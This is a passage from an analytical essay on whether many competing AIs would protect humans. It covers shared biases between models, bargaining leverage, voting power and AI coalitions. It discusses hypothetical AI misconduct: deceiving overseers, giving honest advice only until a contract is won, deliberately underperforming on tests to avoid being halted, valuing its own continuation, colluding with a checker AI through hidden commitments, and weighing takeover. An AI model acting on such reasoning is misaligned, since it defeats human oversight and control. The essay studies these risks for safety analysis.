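Models' values, at least as questionnaires measure them, look even more alike than their errors. In *Knowing But Not Doing*, Huang, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave ten leading models, five American and five Chinese, 3,000 dilemmas taken from Reddit. Each possible answer expressed one of ten values, such as security or benevolence, and the researchers counted how often each model chose each value. The resulting profiles correlated at 0.99 to 1.00 for every pair of models, compared with −0.79 to 0.98 for pairs among 47 Americans. Part of this difference arises because each person answered about 110 questions and most of the models answered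 15,000, so the human profiles contain more chance variation. Two models with the same profile could also disagree about many individual dilemmas.

In that study, the average model's profile matched the average human's almost perfectly, which would be good news if it held generally. *Do LLMs Have Values?* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) found a worse match when it compared 106 models with about 95,000 World Values Survey respondents on a shared ten-value scale. The models clustered at the edge of the human range, and most were further from the closest country than any two countries were from each other. About 92% of the gap came from a shift in the average, and the rest came from differences in spread. The two studies are compatible because a correlation measures the order in which someone ranks the values, not how strongly they hold them.

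*Utility Engineering* (2025) finds that models' preferences grow more alike as the models become more capable, and suggests that overlapping training data is the cause. Together with the results on errors, this is a reason to doubt that superintelligences would vary enough to make up for imperfect alignment.

Similarity between models is easy to overstate, though. A 2025 paper claimed that models form an "Artificial Hivemind" whose answers to creative tasks converge on a few ideas. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) objected that the earlier paper had compared answers to the same prompt with answers to unrelated prompts. By that standard, even answers expressing different ideas often look similar, because they respond to the same request. A fairer comparison still found some of the effect. When fifteen models wrote metaphors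 about time, 80% of the answers included a river. But there were also many less common metaphors, and changing the prompt produced more variety.

The same objection applies to the multiple-choice results. One wrong answer is usually more tempting than the others, so models that get a question wrong will agree more often than if they had picked wrong answers at random. And if the answer key contains a mistake, the best models will all give the correct answer and be marked wrong.

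None of these studies tested whether AIs would turn against people in the same circumstances. Two models could share every misconception about chemistry and still differ in whether they obey their developers. But the models are probably similar because they share training data and methods, which are also likely causes of misalignment. On this evidence, 26% is a more reasonable illustration than 88%, although nobody has measured how strongly misalignment is correlated between AIs.

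### Why one aligned AI may not be enough

An aligned AI that is one of twenty equals has 5% of the power. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein themselves write of a "critical mass" of aligned AIs, and the odds depend heavily on how large that has to be. If each AI still has a 10% chance of being aligned, the chances of getting enough of them are:

| Aligned AIs needed, out of 20 | All independent | 80% chance of a shared cause | One shared cause |
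|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 88% | 26% | 10% |
| 3 | 32% | 14% | 10% |
| 5 | 4% | 9% | 10% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 8% | 10% |

If alignment is hard and humans need at least five aligned AIs, twenty AIs whose alignment is independent are less safe than twenty that are either all aligned or all misaligned. Variety makes it likely that some of the AIs are aligned but very unlikely that most are. Variety is safer if alignment is easier. If each AI had a 40% chance of being aligned, at least five of the twenty independent AIs would be aligned about 95% of the time.

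Some harms also need only one hostile AI. If any unaligned AI could release an engineered pathogen that the aligned ones couldn't stop, having two or three advocates would do little to protect humans. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (2026) discusses the related objection that spreading capability across many agents "multiplies the points of failure". It replies that the objection wrongly assumes the single system is well aligned. If that system's alignment is subtly wrong, there is no backup, which is Bostrom's worry about having all the eggs in one basket. The reply is fair, but a backup helps only with damage that the remaining systems can repair, and even many aligned AIs might be unable to undo a pandemic.

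Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares accept part of the thought experiment in *What if there are lots of different AIs?*, on the website for their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that if people knew how to make one AI in ten good, making a great many might win them a tenth of the universe. The difficulty is achieving that one-in-ten rate. If each AI had a one-in-a-thousand chance of being aligned, twenty independent AIs would include an aligned one only 2% of the time.

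Developers could create variety on purpose, and Dung and Mai recommend favouring alignment techniques that don't share weaknesses with other techniques. Suppose one method has a 30% chance of working and a second, which works or fails independently of the first, has a 20% chance. If every developer uses the better method, there is a 30% chance that all the AIs are aligned. If half of them use the other method instead, the chance that at least half of the AIs are aligned rises to 44%, but the chance that all of them are falls to 6%. The mixture is therefore better if aligning half of the AIs is enough, but using only the better method is safer if a single misaligned AI could release a pathogen.

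### Getting good advice from biased AIs

So far, we have assumed that each AI is either aligned or not. In practice, an AI might share most of a person's aims but differ on a few, and these differences might offset each other across AIs. *Researchers argue for diversity over control in AI development* (King's College London, 2026) describes a related argument that perfect alignment is mathematically impossible and that people should cultivate competing AIs that correct one another. Even if perfect alignment is impossible, it doesn't follow that the AIs' imperfections will offset each other.

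*Emergent Alignment via Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) gives a condition under which variety among AIs would make up for imperfect alignment. In its model, one human user, Alice, must choose an action. How good the action is depends on a fact she doesn't know, such as what is wrong with a patient. Several AIs have information about that fact, and each has its own preference about which action she takes.

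The game proceeds as follows:

1. Each AI commits to a rule for how it will converse. In practice, this means that a company releases a model with fixed weights.
2. Alice learns the rules and decides how to use the AIs.
3. She talks to them, updates her beliefs and chooses an action.
4. Alice and each AI receive a score that depends on her action and on the true state of the world.

The AIs choose their rules with each other in mind. Collina and colleagues study the Nash equilibria of this contest, the situations in which no AI could do better by changing only its own rule.

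Their condition is that some weighted average of the AIs' aims comes close to Alice's aims. Write u(a, y) for her score when she takes action a and the state of the world is y, and Uᵢ(a, y) for the score of AI number i. There must be weights w₁ to wₖ, none of them negative and adding up to 1, and a constant c, such that for every action and every state

|w₁U₁(a, y) + … + wₖUₖ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

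Here ε is the largest remaining error. The convex hull of a set of points is the set of all their weighted averages. For pins on a map, it is the area inside a rubber band stretched around them. Alice's aims have to be inside or close to the convex hull of the AIs' aims, but no single AI's aims have to be close to hers. Nobody needs to know the weights, as long as they exist.

The paper's example is a doctor who consults AIs sponsored by drug companies. Let there be two companies, A and B, each selling one drug, and let half of the patients need each drug. Both AIs care about patients, but each also wants to sell its sponsor's product. With some invented scores:

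| What happens | Doctor | Company A's AI | Company B's AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patient needs A, gets A | 0.6 | 0.9 | 0.3 |
| Patient needs B, gets A | 0.4 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| Patient needs B, gets B | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.9 |
| Patient needs A, gets B | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

Neither AI is well aligned with the doctor. Company A's AI would rather give everyone drug A (average score 0.8) than the right drug (0.6). But whatever one AI gains from a sale, the other loses, so their scores average to the doctor's score in every row, and ε is 0.

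Suppose the doctor tries both AIs and then signs a contract with the better one. If company A's AI recommends drug A to everybody, the doctor averages 0.5 and company B's AI averages 0.2. Company B's AI can win the contract by giving honest advice, which raises its own average to 0.6. If its advice is only slightly more honest than its rival's, company A's AI can respond with more honest advice, and this competition continues until the doctor gets fully honest advice.

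### What the theorems prove

Let V be the score Alice could expect from a single, perfectly aligned AI. If she tests all the AIs and then uses only the best one, she gets at least V − 2ε in every equilibrium (Theorem 6).

To prove this, suppose Alice is more than 2ε worse off than in the ideal case. Then any of the AIs could switch to the rule that a perfectly aligned AI would use, and she would choose it. In an equilibrium no AI gains by switching, so every AI must score the current outcome at least as high as the ideal one. The same is then true of any weighted average of the AIs' scores. But one such average matches Alice's own score to within ε for both outcomes, so she can't be more than 2ε worse off than in the ideal case, which contradicts the assumption.

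In Theorem 1, Alice talks to all of the AIs before each decision. She gets the same guarantee, but only if it makes no difference which AI switches to the ideal rule. This condition holds when a perfectly aligned AI could tell her enough to identify the best action, because she would then take that action whichever AI told her.

Theorems 2 and 5 allow Alice to be less calculating. She reports her honest beliefs in each round of conversation and chooses better actions more often, though not always the best one. An aligned AI only needs to teach her roughly how good each action is. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it subtracts further terms for her imperfect choices and for errors in her estimates. Theorem 5 also assumes that Alice's information and the AIs' information overlap, so that having one makes the other less valuable.

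Theorem 5's guarantee is weak in practice because its allowance for estimation error shrinks extremely slowly as the conversation gets longer. With two possible actions and a 1% chance of failing to reach agreement, getting the main error term down to 0.1 would take about 600 trillion rounds. This is a worst-case bound, so real conversations might settle much sooner, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that they will.

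The AIs also have to know they are competing. Collina and colleagues show this with an example in which a judge hears from a prosecutor and a defence lawyer. Two thirds of defendants are guilty, and the judge scores 2 for a correct verdict and 1 for a wrong one. The two lawyers' scores add up exactly to the judge's. If each lawyer ignores the other, the prosecutor calls everyone guilty and the defence lawyer admits guilt in only half of the guilty cases. The judge then averages 1.67, the same as for convicting everyone without listening to either lawyer. With full information, the judge would average 2.

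### How well the condition holds in tests

Collina and colleagues offer one reason to expect the condition to hold. If every developer aims for Alice's values and errs in its own random direction, the errors should average out as more AIs are added. With ten actions, ten states, a tolerance of 0.1 and a 5% chance of failure, their formula shows that 415 equally weighted AIs are enough. Better-chosen weights could reduce that number. But the AIs would have to be independent attempts at alignment, and only a few companies now train leading models, largely on similar data.

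The next experiment tested whether weighted averages of AIs come closer to human values than single AIs do. For moral judgements, it used 1,000 scenarios from the ETHICS dataset. A language model, GPT-4.1-mini, stood in for the human, with instructions to judge like an ordinary person. Another model rephrased those instructions a hundred times to imitate a hundred imperfect attempts at alignment. The best weighted average of the hundred resulting AIs had a mean squared error about 52% lower than the best single AI's.

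The film test used MovieLens, a dataset of real human ratings, and compared each film's average rating with the ratings of a hundred AI personas. The best weighted average reduced the error by about 71%, or about 75% if the weights didn't have to add up to 1. Weighting every persona equally worked badly on both datasets, and on MovieLens it was worse than the best single AI. This is evidence that the errors weren't random and independent, since such errors would have cancelled in the simple average. The personas apparently shared some errors, and the fitted averages worked by giving most of the weight to a minority of personas, about 26 of the hundred for films and 18 for moral judgements.

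The test closest to the real question used OpinionQA, which contains answers to opinion surveys from Americans and from nine language models. For each of four groups of survey questions, the researchers sampled 50 people and tried to reproduce each person's answers by combining the models' answers. The best combination consistently beat the best single model, and adding models generally helped.

This evidence supports the claim that a combination of a group's members can be a better match than any one member, but it gives weaker support to the theorems. Their condition limits the largest error for any action in any state, while the experiments measured average errors. A combination could match someone's opinions on 99 ordinary questions and be badly wrong on the hundredth, which might be whether to let an AI run the army. The proof of Theorem 6 also works if errors are small on average, but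 the average has to be over the outcomes that competing AIs and an ideal adviser would bring about, not over a set of survey questions.

In simulations of the contest with up to six AIs, Alice always did at least as well as the theory predicts, and going from one AI to two usually helped her significantly. In one set of scores, each AI had the tastes of fans of one film genre, and such differences cancel easily.

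*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) extends the model from one user to many people with different aims. If companies can tailor their AIs to each user, a version of the guarantee holds for everyone. But if each company has to offer the same AI to everyone, as with open-weight models, there can be equilibria in which the AIs tell users essentially nothing useful. A company may withhold information because of what some users would do with it, which also keeps it from the other users.

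### When the AIs have power of their own

In these theorems, the human always chooses the action, so an AI can get what it wants only by influencing her, and she can switch to another AI. This might be a fair description of how people use AI advisers in a human-directed world, but it doesn't apply at all in an AI-directed one. An AI that controls its own factories doesn't need the doctor to prescribe anything, and her preference for a rival's advice doesn't affect what it builds.

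Even if people keep the final decision, they may be unable to judge the AIs they use. Collina and colleagues assume that Alice knows how each AI will behave and draws the right conclusions from what it tells her. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, as is the assumption that the AIs reach an equilibrium, which would be very hard to compute. A superintelligence might be persuasive enough to determine what Alice believes after the conversation.

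The AIs also have to stick to their rules. Collina and colleagues think this assumption fits current models, because companies train them at great expense and then release them with fixed weights, but they expect it to fit less well as AIs change over time. A deceptive superintelligence could break the assumption even without changing, because it could recognise the doctor's trial period and give honest advice only until it has the contract.

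Collusion is harder within the model than one might expect. If the weighted average of the AIs' scores equals Alice's score, then anything that lowers her score must also lower the score of at least one AI with a positive weight. In the doctor's case, the two AIs might agree to split the patients evenly and ignore medical need. Each would then average 0.5, when honest competition would give each 0.6. Some AI always has a reason to defect unless the others threaten it or offer it something in return. However, the model contains only Alice's decision, so the AIs have nothing to offer. Superintelligences with power of their own could trade computing power, territory and much else, if they could make such bargains binding.

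The remaining requirement is that the AIs' biases roughly cancel. Company loyalties can cancel, and national ones might too, if an American AI and a Chinese AI lean in opposite directions. A bias that adds the same amount to every action is also harmless, because the constant c absorbs it. But a bias towards particular actions is a problem if every AI shares it.

Suppose that a single investment fund owns both drug companies, so each AI gains 0.3 from any prescription and loses 0.3 when the doctor prescribes nothing. For patients who need only rest, the doctor scores 0.6 for rest and 0.4 for a needless drug, while each AI scores 0.3 for rest and 0.7 for the drug. If both AIs recommend a drug to these patients, neither has a reason to change, because switching to honest advice would win the doctor's business but lower the AI's own score. No choice of weights helps, because the two AIs score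 every outcome the same way. The smallest possible ε is 0.3, so the theorem guarantees the doctor a score of only 0.6 − 2 × 0.3 = 0.

Current models may already have biases of this kind. *Utility Engineering* inferred from GPT-4o's choices that it valued the wellbeing of other AIs above that of some humans. If every model had that preference, no weighted average of their preferences would remove it. The same paper found that larger models were more opposed to having their values changed, but also more averse to coercive power. Training on human ratings could add another shared bias, towards telling people what they like to hear.

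For superintelligences, the most worrying shared bias would come more from their situation than from their training. An AI that wants to prove theorems and an AI that wants to collect computing power could both do more if humans had less control over them. AIs' different goals might offset each other on almost every other question, but an AI with yet another goal would probably also favor less human control.

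## How much say a weak party gets

Being one party among many AIs would not by itself give humans a say. Pigeons, for example, live in large numbers in almost every city on Earth and have no influence over how people run those cities. If most AIs preferred humans to have less control, humans might still have some influence, but it would have to come from something besides their presence.

A weak party has a say if a rule gives it one, as company law gives a vote to somebody with ten shares. It also has a say if it can withhold something that others want, as the only plumber in a village can. In a world with many superintelligences, it is easier to see how humans might have influence by withholding something than through a rule, at least for a while.

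### What a bargain gives the weaker side

The standard account of what a party gains by withholding its agreement comes from *The Bargaining Problem* (Nash, 1950). Two parties can divide a prize if they agree on how to do it. If they don't agree, each gets some fallback amount, called its disagreement point. Nash assumed that the parties waste nothing, that removing options they wouldn't have chosen makes no difference, and that parties in identical positions get identical results. Only one kind of division meets all of these conditions, the one that makes this product as large as possible:

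(h − d_H) × (a − d_A)

Here h and a are what humans and the AI get from the deal, and d_H and d_A are their disagreement points. If the prize is worth 1 and each side values it in proportion to its size, the product is largest when both sides gain equally. Each side therefore gets its disagreement payoff plus half of what the deal saves:

h = d_H + (1 − d_H − d_A) / 2

Suppose an AI could take 0.95 of the total by force and leave humans nothing, because the fighting would destroy the remaining 0.05. A deal would save that 0.05, and if the two sides split the savings equally, humans would get 0.025. If force would yield the AI only 0.5, a deal would save 0.5 and humans would get 0.25.

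Humans get no larger share under this formula for numbering eight billion, or for having owned the whole prize to begin with. This is the central point of *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni 2026). Bargaining guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which may be far below what it had before the two sides met. Humans could reach a peaceful agreement with an AI, prefer it to no agreement, and still be much worse off than if nobody had built the AI.

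Nash's 1950 paper covers only cases where neither party can affect the other without its consent, which rules out an AI that can use force. *Two-Person Cooperative Games* (Nash, 1953) extends the theory to threats. Under the extended theory, humans can get a larger share of a deal by making an AI's victory less valuable. If they could destroy another 0.4 of the prize while losing, what the AI could get by force would fall from 0.95 to 0.55, and the human share of a deal would rise from 0.025 to 0.225. Humans also get more if they have something the AI can't take. If they could keep 0.1 in a war that gave the AI 0.85, they would get 0.125 from a deal.

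Humans may get less than half of the savings, since Nash assumed equal bargaining skill. Mohseni uses a version in which one side can have more bargaining power, for example because it is more patient or acts faster. If the AI got 90% of the savings, humans would get 0.005 instead of 0.025. Fear of losing everything is also a disadvantage. In the model in *Back to Bargaining Basics* (Rasmusen, 2020), the more risk-averse player gets a smaller share, and Nash's formula has the same effect. If humans valued their share by its square root, so that the first part of it mattered most, they would get 0.17 instead of 0.25 from the AI that could take half by force.

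Adding a second AI raises humans' share only slightly if the two AIs can act together. Ray and Vohra (2024) extend Nash's approach to larger groups by requiring that no coalition gets less from the deal than it could get on its own. Suppose that humans and two AIs are dividing the prize, and that anyone acting alone gets nothing. Without coalitions, each would get a third. If the two AIs could take 0.95 of the prize by acting together, they must get at least that much, so humans get 0.05. This is twice what humans got when they faced a single AI of the same strength.

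### The small state between two blocs

Weak parties do best when the strong are divided. Kirk-Giannini and Goldstein note that small states often have influence as members of coalitions, and suggest that humans could too, even if most of the AIs were unaligned. They don't give historical cases, but parliaments work in a similar way. If two parties have 49 seats each and a third has 2, any two form a majority. The party with 2 seats is as useful a partner as either of the others and can ask for far more than 2% of the ministries.

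Humans would have bargaining power if two blocs of AIs were almost evenly matched and people still ran enough power stations to decide which bloc won. Both blocs would have reason to bid for human help, even if neither liked humans. Mohseni finds that competition between AIs can raise the human share to the full value of what humans add, but no higher. In a close war, that value might be very large. But if an AI could do 98% as well without humans, it would offer them at most 2% of what it could gain with their help, however many rivals were bidding.

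Humans have this kind of influence only when the blocs are almost equally strong. If one bloc has a strength of 60, the other 40, and humans 2, neither bloc needs the humans, because their support wouldn't change which bloc is stronger. A bloc may also find it easier to threaten humans than to reward them, as has often happened to small countries between two large armies.

A bloc that promises humans a share of the spoils in return for their help may also break that promise. Once it has won, it no longer needs their help, so it would share only if it had some other reason to. Humans would have to get their share in advance, in some form that the winner couldn't easily take back.

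### When a vote counts

Suppose instead that the AIs settle matters by majority vote, and that humanity as a whole has 1 vote while each AI has 5. One might expect humanity to have about a fifth as much power as an AI. We can check this with the Penrose-Banzhaf count. For each voter, it counts the possible combinations of the other voters' choices in which that voter is decisive, meaning that its choice changes the result.

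With 20 AIs, there are 101 votes and a proposal needs 51. The human vote decides the outcome only when exactly ten AIs are in favour, because the proposal then has 50 votes and needs one more. This happens in 184,756 of the 1,048,576 possible combinations of AI votes, or 17.6%.

An AI is decisive when the other voters supply between 46 and 50 votes. This happens when ten of the other 19 AIs are in favour and humans are against, or when nine are in favour and so are humans. Each case can happen in 92,378 ways, which again adds up to 184,756 out of 1,048,576. Humans are therefore decisive as often as any single AI, with a fifth as many votes.

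With one more AI, there are 106 votes and a proposal needs 54. Ten AIs and the humans have only 51 votes, while eleven AIs have 55 without the humans, so the human vote never changes the outcome. Humans would need 5 votes, as many as each AI has, to ever be decisive.

It would be strange for humanity's influence to depend on whether the number of AIs is odd or even, and this happens only because the AIs have exactly equal votes. If their votes varied widely around an average of 5, humans would be decisive perhaps 3 or 4% of the time, about a fifth as often as a typical AI. That is probably closer to what people mean by a small voice among many.

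If the AIs vote as a bloc, the humans' votes never change the result. All 20 AIs together have 100 votes, but a bloc of 11 is enough, because its 55 votes always win. The other nine AIs are then as powerless as the humans.

Something like the case with 21 AIs happened in Europe. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (Mayer, 2018) describes the voting rules of the European Economic Community's Council of Ministers from 1958 to 1972. Germany, France and Italy had 4 votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands 2 each, and Luxembourg 1. A proposal from the European Commission needed 12 of the 17 votes. Every other country had an even number of votes, so together they could never supply exactly 11, and Luxembourg's vote could never change the result.

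Mayer argues that Luxembourg had influence anyway. Decisions that didn't require a Commission proposal also needed the approval of four of the six countries, so Luxembourg was decisive in one situation, when the three large countries were the only others in favour. It also worked closely with Belgium and the Netherlands. If these three had first voted among themselves and then cast their 5 votes together, Luxembourg would have been decisive in 18.75% of combinations, half as often as Germany.

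Humans could try the same thing. Suppose there are 21 AIs, and humans and two of the AIs settle their position by a two-out-of-three vote, then cast their 11 votes together. Humans go from never being decisive to being decisive 17.6% of the time. But this requires two AIs that will vote against their own preferences whenever the humans and the other AI outvote them, and an AI that would do this reliably is already substantially aligned.

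Being decisive is also less valuable than it sounds. The count treats each vote as an independent coin flip, but AIs with similar training, or with a shared interest in limiting human control, might vote 20 to 0 on the questions that matter most to people. A decisive voter can also choose only between the options on the ballot, so humans might cast the deciding vote between two plans for the solar system that both leave them without farmland.

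Above all, the vote depends on the AIs respecting the voting rule. In 1965 France boycotted the Council, and the crisis ended with a compromise that gave each country an informal veto when its vital interests were at stake. Luxembourg also benefited from the veto, and its prime minister, Pierre Werner, had proposed the compromise. But the Community changed its practice because a strong member stopped attending. A boycott by Luxembourg would probably have had less effect, and superintelligences would have even less reason to wait for a human vote that they could ignore without consequences.

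### What humans could hold back

If no rule guarantees humans a say, their only leverage is to withhold their labor or cooperation. At present, that gives them a lot of leverage. The essay *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* observes that truck drivers can halt an economy by striking, police can stand aside while protesters bring down a government, and soldiers can mutiny. Even a dictator depends on these people, but a ruler whose AIs drive the trucks and fight the wars does not, and neither does an AI that rules for itself.

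Mohseni combines this dependence with humans' ability to do damage. Let θ be the fraction of its output that an AI could produce without humans, and γ the fraction it would lose in a conflict with them. Let x be the share of resources that humans need to be as well off as they were before AI. An AI that doesn't care about humans will agree to leave them better off than that only if

x < (1 − θ) + γ

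As AI helps people do more with the same resources, they need a smaller share to be as well off as before AI. In Mohseni's example, if each unit became five times as productive in human hands, humans would need 20% of the total. If an AI could produce 90% of its output without them, and they could destroy 5%, it would give up at most 15%, leaving humans worse off than before. If resources became ten times as productive, humans would need only 10%, and a deal that left them better off might be possible, though they might still get less than the most the AI would give up.

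The result depends on how fast θ rises and γ falls. Mohseni assumes, rather than derives, that both happen as AIs improve, and acknowledges that the economy might keep creating new tasks for people. The assumption seems reasonable for superintelligence, though the speed could differ a lot between the things people might withhold.

Labour probably loses its value first, at least for work done on a computer. It is also hard to withhold, because workers compete with each other. If an AI needs a thousand technicians and a million people could do the job, anyone who asks for more than the minimum will lose it to someone else. Mohseni shows that suppliers of an input have leverage only if the AI can't get the same thing elsewhere. To have that leverage, the technicians would need something like a strike that every one of them joins.

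Control of infrastructure should last longer. An AI needs chips, electricity and data centres, and even a very clever one would need time to build replacements. But only the people who control this infrastructure have the leverage. In one of Mohseni's calculations, a small group controls the computing supply chain and stays better off than before AI until the AIs are almost independent. Everyone else needs a strongly aligned AI much sooner. Even this group's leverage ends once robots can run the whole supply chain, from the mine to the chip factory.

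People also have legal authority. They own the land, issue the permits and command the armies, so an AI that wants to build a power station without a fight needs their permission. But if AIs do the work of courts and police, that requirement holds only as far as those AIs enforce it. An AI might also persuade people to give permission. The research group AI Impacts expects AI to outdo humans at political strategy and persuasion as well as at work and investment, which are most of the ways people now gain influence.

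Humans' ability to do damage doesn't depend on anyone needing them, so it could outlast their other sources of influence. People could cut off electricity or bomb data centres, but this threat weakens as an AI grows. They might always be able to destroy ten data centres, but that is 10% of an AI's computing power when it has a hundred and only 0.1% when it has ten thousand. An AI also has good reason to disable any weapon that could seriously hurt it, preferably before humans use it.

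Threats to do damage also have to be believable. In the simplest model in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence* (Thompson, 2025), humans punish an AI for stealing only if the punishment would hurt them less than the theft did. If an AI took 1% of the electricity supply, shutting down the grid in response would hurt people more than the theft, so the AI could keep the 1% and perhaps take another 1% the following year.

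Thompson is more optimistic than Mohseni, partly for a reason that depends on there being several AIs. Suppose each AI rules a territory and can take whatever people there produce. If it takes everything, they move some of their production to a rival that takes less. For example, if taking everything yields 100 this year and 20 in every later year, while taking a moderate amount yields 60 every year, the AI does at least as well by being moderate as long as next year matters at least half as much to it as this year. Thompson expects a superintelligence to be patient, and concludes that the worst outcome happens only if humans can't punish the AI, they can't leave, and the AI cares little about the future.

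However, the threat to leave works only if the AI needs the people who would go. If it could run their mines with robots and still make 60 a year, it would do better by taking everything, however patient it was. Thompson replies that even a far more capable AI might leave some work to humans, because its time is better spent elsewhere. But the AI's gains from this trade would have to exceed what it could gain by using people's land and energy itself.

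If human leverage shrinks over time, people would be better off using it early. Mohseni considers a case in which humans can halt AI development now or continue and bargain with a more powerful AI later. Both sides might gain from continuing if the AI could guarantee humans a decent share afterwards. If it can't make that guarantee, humans do better to halt.

People may not know when they are about to lose their leverage. If an AI expects people to halt it once they see how capable it is, it has a reason to do badly on their tests. In Mohseni's model, this also applies to aligned AIs if they value continuing to run, so a poor test result might not help people judge the AI's ability or intentions at all.

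### Seizing power or sharing the world

Whether an AI would bother to bargain depends on what it expects from taking over. Joe Carlsmith, in *A framework for thinking about AI power-seeking*, breaks this decision into five factors:

- how satisfied the AI would be with the best peaceful alternative
- how much it would value the world after a successful takeover
- how much it dislikes what it would have to do along the way, such as lying or killing
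- how likely it thinks it is to succeed
- how much it dislikes trying and failing

Carlsmith argues that the classic case for AI risk depends heavily on takeover being very easy. An AI that is almost certain to succeed can ignore the consequences of failure. If it also has many ways to take over, it can probably find one that doesn't involve anything it objects to. Even if it could get 99% of what it wanted peacefully, it might take over for the last 1%.

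Once success is less certain, the AI has to compare the peaceful alternative with a gamble that could leave it worse off. The table uses invented values, with failure worth 0 in every row.

| AI | Value of takeover | Value of sharing | Takes over if its chance exceeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants as many resources as possible, acts alone | 100 | 3 | 3% |
| The same, but strongly dislikes lying and killing | 30 | 3 | 10% |
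| One of 20 AIs that would split the world equally | 5 | 3 | 60% |
| Gets nearly all it wants from a small share | 100 | 99 | 99% |

The third row is the most encouraging for people who hope for a multipolar world. Carlsmith points out in a follow-up post that an AI can expect only a small share of the gains if it needs many partners to take over. The effect could be weaker than the table suggests, because twenty AIs acting together would also be more likely to succeed than one.

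The follow-up post also discusses value fragility, the idea that slightly different values lead to very different worlds when somebody very powerful pursues them. People usually worry that this would make an AI's ideal future worthless to humans, but it could also make a human future worthless to an AI. Sharing would then be worth almost nothing to the AI, and it would take almost any gamble. Carlsmith isn't sure that value fragility is true, and notes that humans with different values would probably share control of a human-run future, which might leave more in it for an AI to like.

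Humans could try to make sharing more attractive by promising AIs a reasonable place in the world. Carlsmith thinks this could make conflict less likely if the promises were credible. It would be especially useful with early AIs, which couldn't take over easily and might help people prepare for stronger ones. The offer becomes less persuasive as an AI's chance of taking over approaches 100%, because it could then have everything.

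A commenter on Carlsmith's framework thought the danger was overstated, since people have long lived among powerful others who don't share their values, and violent takeovers are rarer than the theory seems to imply. Another commenter replied that Neanderthals went extinct largely because of modern humans, without any single violent takeover. The first commenter agreed that AI could be risky, but thought it wouldn't be very bad in itself if AIs lawfully acquired almost all the wealth. On that view, humans might be safe in the sense of surviving but have very little say.

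It is also unclear whether a balance of power among AIs would help people who had none. Carlsmith compares one AI that fills the universe with paperclips to several that divide it up and make paperclips, staples and thumbtacks. Many people feel that give-and-take among different agents should produce something better than a universe divided this way. Carlsmith takes the feeling seriously but hasn't found a good argument for it. Carlsmith is also more hopeful about preventing any single AI from being able to take over alone than about preventing a group of AIs with different values from doing it together.

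## Whether AIs would reach agreements that leave humans out

Carlsmith's worry about groups of AIs assumes that AIs with different values could trust one another enough to act together. Eliezer Yudkowsky thinks superintelligences could. In point 34 of a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone, he predicts that 20 superintelligences with different goals would cooperate with one another but not with humans. He argues that they could examine each other's code to work out who would keep a promise, and that humans couldn't take part because they can't reason reliably about a superintelligence's code.

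Point 35 applies this to plans for playing AIs off against each other. Suppose one AI designs microscopic machines and a second checks the designs for hidden dangers. The designer secretly wants to fill the universe with staples and the checker wants paperclips, which gives the checker a reason to expose the designer. But the designer could commit itself to giving half of the universe to any checker that approves its designs. A checker that could verify this commitment would have a very strong reason to approve them. Alternatively, the designer could hide a new superintelligence in the design, built to divide the universe between the designer and the checker, in a form that only another superintelligence would recognise. In either case, the humans would see only that the design had passed inspection.

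### How two programs can trust each other

The standard model of this problem is the prisoner's dilemma. Suppose two AIs have agreed on a border. Each must decide once, without knowing the other's decision, whether to respect it or raid the other side.

| | Second AI respects | Second AI raids |
|---|---|---|
| First AI respects | 3 each | First gets 0, second gets 5 |
| First AI raids | First gets 5, second gets 0 | 1 each |

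Each AI does better by raiding, whether the other holds back (5 instead of 3) or raids (1 instead of 0). Both therefore raid and get 1, although both would have preferred the 3 they would get if neither raided.

In 2004, the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz showed how this changes if each side leaves the decision to a program that can read the other side's program. For example, an AI could submit a program that respects the border if the other program is identical to it and raids otherwise. If both AIs submit this program, both get 3. An AI that submits anything else is raided and gets at most 1, so neither has a reason to change. This works even if the AIs have no court to enforce an agreement, no reputations to protect and no expectation of meeting again.

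Exact matching is a fragile basis for trust, because one extra space in the text would start a war. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* (2014), Barasz, Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, found programs that cooperate even when their texts differ. The simplest, FairBot, searches for a mathematical proof that the other program will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise. Two FairBots might seem likely to get stuck, each waiting for the other, but they cooperate:

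1. Let S be the statement "both FairBots respect the border."
2. Suppose S had a proof. Each FairBot would find it, conclude that the other will respect the border, and respect it too. S would then be true.
3. The system of arithmetic in which they search can carry out step 2 itself. It therefore proves "if S has a proof, S is true."
4. Löb's theorem, a 1955 result in logic, says that a system which proves this about a statement also proves the statement.
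5. S therefore has a proof, both FairBots find it, and both respect the border.

This version gives the programs unlimited time to search. Andrew Critch later proved a similar result for programs with limited computing time.

FairBot never cooperates with a program that defects against it, provided the proof system is sound. But it also cooperates with programs that always cooperate, even though it could exploit them. The same paper describes PrudentBot, which cooperates only if it can also prove that the other program would defect against one that always defects. PrudentBot cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself, and exploits programs that always cooperate.

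Humans would be at a disadvantage even if an AI could scan their brains and predict them perfectly. To deter a raid, people would have to respect the border only if the AI did. If they can't understand the AI's code, they can't make their decision depend on it. They will then decide the same way whatever the code contains, so the AI gets more by raiding. Humans' inability to tell whom to trust is a bigger obstacle than their own untrustworthiness.

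However, these theorems show only that cooperation is possible. Tennenholtz proved that programs can sustain any outcome that gives each player more than the minimum the others could force on it. Mutual raiding is still an equilibrium, since an AI facing a program that always raids can do no better than raid. Yudkowsky's prediction therefore needs a further argument about which equilibrium the AIs would choose. Superintelligences would presumably notice that they could all do better, but they might disagree about how to divide the gains. If two AIs each run a program that accepts only deals giving that AI at least 60% of the gains, they will fight even though each can read the other's code. Readable code might even encourage each AI to try to make such a demand first, a problem that researchers call a commitment race.

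### Merging two goals into one

Two AIs could avoid having to trust each other indefinitely by building a joint successor that pursues both of their goals, then giving it their resources. They would have to check the successor only once. People who write about AI often call such a deal a value handshake. Yudkowsky's hidden superintelligence is an example.

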